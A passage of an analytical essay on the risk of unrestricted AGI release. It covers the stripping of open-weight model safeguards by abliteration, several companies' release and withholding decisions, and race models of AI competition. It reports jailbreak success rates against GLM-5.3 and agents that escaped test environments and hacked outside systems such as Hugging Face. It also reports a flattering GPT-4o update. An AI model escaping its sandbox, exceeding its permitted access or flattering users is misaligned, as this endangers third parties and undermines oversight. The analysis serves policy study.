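Someone who publishes an altered 8-billion-parameter model might help a novelist and a few fraudsters, but runs almost no risk of killing millions of people. An AGI could kill millions, including the person who released it and their family. Many of the people who now publish altered models would presumably stop if they believed this.

The law might stop others. Gizmodo points out that no US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, so Americans who remove them have had little to fear. Weak rules haven't deterred people much. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues identified, 25 were using a model commercially in breach of its licence. But a company that ignores a licence might still obey a law that carried a prison sentence, so we can't tell from this behaviour how people would respond to a serious penalty.

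There is also reason to expect people to keep removing safeguards. Models have become much stronger since 2023, and people have not obviously become more reluctant to alter them. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that someone has already removed safeguards from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. They used abliteration, about a month after the model's release. If people became more cautious as models became more dangerous, we might expect them to leave the strongest open models alone, or at least to wait longer before altering them.

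This is suggestive, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. Researchers could check whether the most prolific producers of modified models passed over the most capable models they had the hardware to modify. If some did, that would be the first good evidence that private individuals hold back as the stakes rise. Researchers would also have to ask them why, since a producer might skip a model only because someone else had already modified it.

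Habit could matter more than deliberate choice in the release of an unrestricted AGI. The people who run accounts that repackage models on request would probably treat an AGI's weights like any other upload, as long as they could handle a file of that size. They could do this without wanting an unrestricted AGI or even noticing that they had one.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, too soon for anyone outside Google to have learned much about what the model could do. If a company published an AGI's weights without recognising it as one, people might remove its safeguards the same day, thinking it was like the models they had modified before.

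## What have AI companies released, and what have they held back?

Weidmann could remove the refusals from Gemma 4 only because Google had already published the model's weights. The company that builds one of the strongest models is the first to decide whether to release it, and has usually tested it by then, so we can compare what the company knew with what it did. The decisions we hear about are a biased sample, because a company that quietly shelves a dangerous model gets no news coverage, and one that never looks for danger has nothing to report.

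### GPT-2, held back on a guess

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

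In 2019 nobody had a good way to measure how dangerous a model like GPT-2 was, so OpenAI was mostly guessing. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI can't have achieved much by withholding it for another three months. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than many models that now run on a phone, and the fears about it look excessive today. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in advance, and it couldn't have taken the weights back once it had released them.

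### Mythos Preview, held back on evidence

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, its researchers had tested how well the model wrote exploits, code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. The model could find complex flaws, turn them into the building blocks of an attack, and combine those into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic didn't make the model generally available.

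Anthropic instead gave access to a group of companies and other trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Its safety framework didn't require this, so the company was using its own judgement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also written at Anthropic, explains that the company expected many other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but each one stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

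A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good the model is, so outside assessments are useful. Outsiders mostly agreed with the claims about Mythos Preview. The first published scores were hard to interpret because several tests were too easy for the best models. On newer, harder tests, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws and much better at it than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) was more sceptical, pointing out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model. This objection weakens the claims about finding bugs more than the claims about exploiting them.

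The wider public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners an upgrade, Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. According to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026), Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the safeguards for any request. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report ways around the safeguards.

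Anthropic held back the general release until it had safeguards it trusted, then reserved the version without safeguards for users it had vetted. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it never considered publishing the weights of either version. This is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up sales because of a danger it had measured, though it gave up only two months of them.

### gpt-oss and its deliberately misused copies

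OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, the company's researchers tried before the release to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by retraining it themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes two rounds of this. In the first, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. In the second, they trained it on hacking contests that require breaking into a practice system. They then compared the altered models with two groups of existing models.

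Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the "High" danger level in its safety framework. Compared with other companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

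OpenAI's experiment measured how dangerous its researchers could make the model with the methods available in August 2025. This is about the right experiment to run before an irreversible release, and any company considering publishing an AGI ought to run something like it. But it could not measure how dangerous the model might become with better methods, which anyone who kept a copy can go on trying indefinitely.

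The two comparisons also measure different things. The model did worse than o3, which suggested that it was not very dangerous in itself. It also added little to what other open models could already do, but that would be true even of a very dangerous model if someone else had published a similar one first.

### Z.ai's two weeks

In mid-June 2026, about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for free under a licence that lets people do almost anything with it. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting certain kinds of flaw.

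GLM-5.2 was much weaker at building attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put its cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent, so an attacker wouldn't need an altered copy for that.

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, and Anthropic's best entry in the comparison scored 78%. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that its cyber skills "developed faster than we expected" and calls them emergent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so "emergent" is a little misleading, though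 the skills may well have exceeded the company's expectations.

Z.ai acknowledged in its launch post that the model had "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skills help both attackers and defenders, as quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company gave the model to selected security partners first and held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished safety tests and strengthened the safeguards. An expert at the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. By contrast, Moonshot, another Chinese company, had published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

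Z.ai published because, in its view, small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong tools too, and a few closed companies shouldn't decide who gets them. It had some evidence for this. In July an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

Z.ai also announced that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But that limit, like the company's monitoring and screening of requests, would apply only on its own servers. For people who ran the weights elsewhere, the only remaining safeguard would be the refusals trained into the model.

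Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that people put altered versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. By September, Abliteration was selling access to one.

Anthropic's tests showed a smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and American models than CAISI's did. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, with a score of 61.1% on ExploitBench against 100%. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at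 each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American model at the time, and American models had improved since April.

The two results are fairly consistent. GLM-5.3 was behind September's most advanced models but about level with the model Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release five months earlier.

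Vonk also objects to Anthropic's warning on the grounds that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to the company's own models and that its analysis leaves out Z.ai's two-week wait. He thinks the concern can be both genuine and convenient. CAISI, which has no models to sell, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anthropic probably should have mentioned the wait, but the wait does little to rebut the finding, because whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks could be removed.

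### An update that OpenAI withdrew

A company can make a bad release without deciding to accept a danger. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's own account, published that May, the routine tests looked good and users who tried the new version in a trial tended to like it. A few of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have settled the matter, so it relied on the favourable results and launched. It later said that this was the wrong decision and that it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they were hard to measure.

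This could happen without anyone at OpenAI being reckless, because the company had numbers that supported launching and only a feeling that it shouldn't. A team deciding whether to launch an AGI could be in the same position if the system did well on every test but a few people who had spent time with it were uneasy.

The correction was quick for two reasons that might not apply to an AGI. Users noticed the flattery almost at once and posted examples, and OpenAI still controlled the model. If it had published the weights, the users who liked the flattering version could have kept running it indefinitely.

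### Meta's retreat and partial return

Meta promised more openness than any other American company, then changed course. In early 2024 Zuckerberg promised an open AGI, but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The company reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and went back to releasing closed models.

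Meta began to open its models again in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release. He argued that a small number of companies or institutions shouldn't control superintelligence, and that the risks should be addressed through a balance of power that favours people.

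On October 15, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta says it runs on a top-end Apple desktop computer. That weakens one of the barriers to ordinary people using the largest open models. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework.

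But Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which remains closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, cited security and performance in connection with the company's choices.

So Meta, which promised in 2024 to open-source AGI, now open-sources its second-best model. If it kept to that practice after building an AGI, it would keep the AGI closed until it had something better. Zuckerberg's essay on superintelligence reads more like the 2024 promise. The essay and the practice are hard to reconcile, and Meta has reversed itself twice in under three years, so neither is a reliable guide to what it would do.

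### Conditions written in advance

Two other companies have written rules for when they would publish model weights. These rules are better evidence than a survey answer, because customers and critics can hold the company to them, but weaker evidence than an actual decision to release or withhold a model.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, set out its position on open weights at the end of July 2026, shortly after publishing a model called Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) addresses whether a model is safe, including if someone removes its guardrails, and whether the world is ready for it. The second question is more original. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous once organisations have patched most of them, so the company might hold such a model back this year and publish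 it unchanged next year.

In the meantime it would widen access in steps, for instance by letting vetted defenders use the model on its servers. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It has not specified a test score that would rule out publication, so the decision depends heavily on who interprets the evidence.

Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests on Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained a version to test for worst-case harm, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that publishing the weights probably wouldn't add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company says a model no more capable than existing ones could still add risk if it were easier to misuse. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or to be customised easily, would make it more dangerous.

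DeepSeek's policy, which the company published in December 2026, is more definite. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises its three levels:

| Level | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Publication allowed |
| L2 | Level with the strongest open-weight model or better, but short of the world frontier | Analysis against its safety red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval, and tests with the guardrails off |
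| L3 | At the world frontier or beyond | No publication unless DeepSeek can show and document a sufficient margin of safety |

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek judges each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that is mediocre overall could still reach L3 in one of them. Approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's own servers doesn't count as approval to publish its weights. According to Inc. Russia, the company can delay a model that fails at L3, replace it with another version, or limit what it can do.

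In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model. The company may have been testing in private, as a source told the South China Morning Post that September (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*), but it published no results. Other Chinese developers had rarely published any either. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

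DeepSeek hasn't yet refused to publish a model under the policy, so we don't know whether it would. The company acknowledges that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and its own staff would decide whether a margin of safety is large enough.

### A standard that other companies can lower

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek all compare a new model with existing open models. This is a sensible way to judge the marginal risk of a release, but it makes the standard depend on the least cautious company.

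Suppose DeepSeek's policy had been in force in the summer of 2026 and had relied on ExploitBench alone. At the start of August, the best open model in Z.ai's comparison was Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%. A new open-weight model scoring 40% would have been at L2, so DeepSeek would have had to analyse it, test it without guardrails and approve it before release. By the start of September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. The same 40% model would then have been at L1 and could have been released without those steps, although it had not changed and nobody had shown that it was safe.

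The top level has a similar problem. DeepSeek defines L3 by the world frontier, so a model falls short of it if a competitor has a better one. If an American company built an AGI and kept it closed, and DeepSeek built a slightly weaker one a few months later, DeepSeek's would be at L2 in every area where it trailed the first. DeepSeek would still have to analyse it against the red lines, which might well prevent its release, but the strict presumption against publishing wouldn't apply. A fixed limit, such as whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, wouldn't depend on what competitors had built.

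Some companies have tried to avoid the choice by removing dangerous skills from their models. The Bulgarian report says that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether training can separate dangerous skills from general intelligence. It calls this an open research question. Separating them would be very useful for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular virus, but is less promising for hacking, which draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer.

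### Danger, money or both?

Releasing or withholding a model is often both the safer and the more profitable choice, and in those cases the decision reveals little about the motive. OpenAI gave away gpt-oss after finding the danger low, but the model was also weaker than o3, which OpenAI already sold. Meta published Muse Spark and withheld Muse Wonder, as we would expect whether it feared misuse of its best model or wanted to charge for it.

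The informative cases are the few in which caution and commercial interest conflict. Anthropic gave up income when it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of a danger that it had measured and others later confirmed. The limited release also had benefits. It needed fewer chips and brought Anthropic close to important customers, and the publicity can't have hurt a company that by June had confidentially filed to go public. OpenAI, which had also filed, launched a hacking model privately in April and set up a similar group of partners. Companies could evidently now afford this kind of restraint, and perhaps boast about it.

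GLM-5.3 also scored high on measures of danger, but Z.ai still published the weights. The company wins developers abroad through openness and low prices. It may sincerely believe that open tools help defenders more than attackers, and it did delay the release by two weeks for safety. But the delay was short, and Z.ai fixed its length in advance, which suggests that the release didn't depend on the test results.

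These cases suggest that companies respond to measured danger mostly by changing how and when they release a model. No company abandoned a model it had expected to make money from. Danger had the most effect where a company had another way to earn money. Anthropic, for example, sold to vetted partners first and then sold everyone a version with safeguards. A developer whose whole appeal is free weights has no such halfway option, so DeepSeek's first L3 model will be a much harder test than any the company has faced.

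### How long holding back lasts

Companies have held models back for anything from two weeks to nine months, and others caught up within half a year.

| Model held back | When its developer widened access | When someone else published a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full weights after nine months | After six months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A public version with safeguards after two months | After nearly five months (GLM-5.3) |
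| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Full weights after two weeks | Nobody had by then |

It is not clear that either company in the first two cases gave up its caution because a rival had published something similar. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 three months after the Brown graduates' copy appeared, but it cited the lack of misuse. Anthropic released Fable 5 before GLM-5.3 existed. The American companies also did not drop their limits straight away after GLM-5.3 came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's registration requirements for their most capable hacking models as permanent, in contrast to Z.ai's temporary ones.

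In June 2026, OpenAI loosened its limits for a narrower group by making GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive. It also made the model more capable, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos 5 on key tests. By then, the two companies were competing to offer vetted customers the less restricted model.

Withholding a model gives less protection once attackers can download a similar one. Anthropic could keep the unguarded Mythos from the public for years, but from late August 2026 an attacker could download a model about as good as the first version. By then, defenders had had better tools for nearly five months because of Anthropic's restraint. That is enough time to patch a lot of software, but it would be far too little to prepare for an AGI that could help people make new diseases, or for one that was itself trying to escape human control.

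### Kept for the company's own use

Internal deployment prevents people outside the company from misusing the model, and to them it can look like restraint. But it doesn't limit what the model itself might do while the company is running it.

The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed several cases, including this one, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems to complete their tasks. Brockman called the Hugging Face break-in "a watershed moment for cybersecurity", mainly because it previewed what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. But it happened while OpenAI was testing the model, which hadn't been stolen, and no attacker was involved.

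## How does competition change a developer's decision?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose its market to rivals, and one of them may cause the disaster it wanted to prevent. Without rivals, it would lose little except time. Economists study this situation with race models, in which rivals trade safety for speed because finishing first brings a larger reward. "Safety" in these models means any precaution that slows a team down, from extra testing to safeguards on the finished system. The models therefore apply to unrestricted release only to the extent that safeguards delay a company or cost it money.

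### Two teams that know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, so *e* is the share of the AI's value that a team loses when a rival wins.

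Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is roughly what it can expect from racing. If it stays back, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays back only if

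*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader would also lose everything in a disaster, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower back. That is *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would race, because it could expect almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying back.

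Both teams would be better off if the leader could take every precaution without being overtaken. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower can't credibly promise to stay behind, because overtaking a fully careful leader would be worth almost 0.8 to it.

The race is safer when the leader is further ahead or the teams care less about who wins. In this example, doubling the lead (*D*) or halving how much the teams care about who wins (*e*) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If the teams are level, the leader takes no precautions.

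### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens on average when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
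| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely comes first out of five. With *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

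More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a slightly smaller safety margin would win it the race, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether the extra risk would change the result. AI companies publish test scores but often keep their newest models private, so each has only partial knowledge of where it stands.

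The percentages come from invented numbers and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is only one prize, and that each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others. Real AI companies can make money in second place, and they watch each other constantly.

### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify a race between frontier AI companies. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety researchers more time, and a catastrophe at any company ruins every company.

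Gan compares racing labs to labs that follow a common rule, which sets the same research share for all of them. The rule maximises the labs' joint profits and does not account for the harm to everyone else.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
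| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under these assumptions, even companies that cared only about profit would want to stop almost all capability research for a while if they could be sure their rivals would do the same.

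Labs race because each one needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify waiting than the industry as a whole does. In Gan's model, money is worth 0.25% less for each month it is delayed, so the industry should wait another month if that lowers the total risk, counted as the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A single lab counts only a third of the risk it creates, because its two rivals bear the rest, so it would need a reduction of 0.75 points. Waiting also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which raises the reduction it needs by another 7.5 points. The lab therefore waits only if a month's delay lowers the total risk by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as the industry would require.

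Gan attributes much of the danger to the "contest", meaning the competition for the prize, but the share depends on the order of the calculation. Taking away the reward for arriving early, before any other change, closes 91% of the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe. If each lab already had to count all the risk from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, which falls to 44% when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

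### Which of these numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the guess that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half the industry's value, and that computing power doubles every six months. The model's result of 69 months depends on all of these inputs.

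Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. He set it so that labs would spend half their computing power on research, which means he attributes to competition any speed the other causes can't explain. The resulting value is at least moderate. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three labs were level.

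This method could exaggerate the effect of competition, because all the labs in the model know the true risk. A real company might go fast because it thinks the risk is low. When Gan set the chance of catastrophe below about 12%, impatience and the share of the risk that falls on others were enough to explain why labs devote half their computing power to research, even without competition. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. That figure wasn't specifically about a fast takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but many people in the labs may well put the risk low enough that they would hurry even without rivals.

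### What one careful lab achieves

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the other two are free to choose, they cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring, because the other two labs still create most of the danger.

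Gan is right that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still be an enormous achievement for one company. That company would give up its chance of the prize, though, while its rivals would share the benefit of the lower risk. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule wouldn't hold either, since each would gain by breaking it.

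Gan also found that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead by hurrying. Extra research by one lab would help every lab finish sooner and make all of their systems riskier. That lab would then have to weigh all of the added risk against the small benefit of earning money sooner.

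This result is a poor argument for releasing an AGI openly. Gan describes labs that share research findings, which they could do without publishing a model's weights. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is an AI that fails or escapes its developers' control, so the result doesn't account for strangers misusing openly released weights. Real openness would also fall short of the ideal. Gan notes that a lab gets a head start if it publishes late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published.

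### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a joint safety promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team and then an independent auditor should check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

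Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

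The accord could still make an unrestricted AGI less likely. It covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor might notice a company running a powerful model internally without safeguards. But none of the four layers prevents a company from publishing a model's weights, and Chinese developers that publish theirs, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, didn't sign.

The accord also doesn't limit how fast labs go. In Gan's model, it therefore leaves the race as fast as before, because every lab still gains as much from hurrying. Audits might push labs to do more safety work, but this would help only partly. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4%. The chance is higher when labs race because they offset some of the extra safety by going faster,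 raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power.

We can't use Gan's model to judge how well the audits would work. They might do more good if the companies shared the results, since each company would then have some evidence that its rivals weren't skimping on safety. The accord doesn't require the companies to make the results public.

### What people do in an experimental race

Race models assume that people calculate how to respond to competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company in a technology race.

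In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

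Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The payoffs make this a difficult game. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, if both players always choose Safe, they earn 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even after allowing for the setback. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

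Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

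The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time, so people did respond to the size of the risk, but only weakly. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

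The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Even the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance. These findings were exploratory and need to be tested again with new participants.

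The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because everyone had a rival. A comparison group that played alone, with the same risks and a fixed prize for reaching a set number of steps, could have tested this.

The participants were ordinary internet users who played for a bonus of a few pounds. Their average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa. A chief executive deciding about an AGI would have more to lose, more time to think, and lawyers and colleagues to consult. But the players bore the full loss from their own setbacks, whereas an AGI developer would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe. Even so, the players took large risks, so making developers pay for the harm they cause may not be enough to make them careful while a rival is close behind.

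Copying a rival could also promote safety. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled the game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%, but opening with Safe and then copying the rival did best when it was 90%. Two players who both open with Safe and then copy each other never choose Unsafe.

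### Games with people playing labs and states

In simulation games, players act as AI companies and governments. Unlike the paired strangers in the experiment, they can negotiate, form alliances and break promises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from such games in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

Games like this can reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out, such as a government seizing a lab, but they are poor at measuring how often people would make those moves. Players who work on AI policy may already know the arguments for cooperation, while those who came for fun may start a war to see what happens. The organisers also write the rules that decide whether a reckless launch ends in disaster, so players may learn to expect whatever the organisers believe. To find out what lab leaders would do, researchers would have to recruit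 lab leaders and run the same scenario with many groups.

### When customers reward safety

Competition can also make companies more careful, because customers don't want products that embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with travellers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

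An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each agency has a reason to spend on safety. Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

The company that supplies the model has a weaker reason to spend on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it can recover only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little. This matters for AGI because the supplier decides whether to train refusals into a model, monitor its use or publish its weights. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending by leaving the agencies with less profit to spend.

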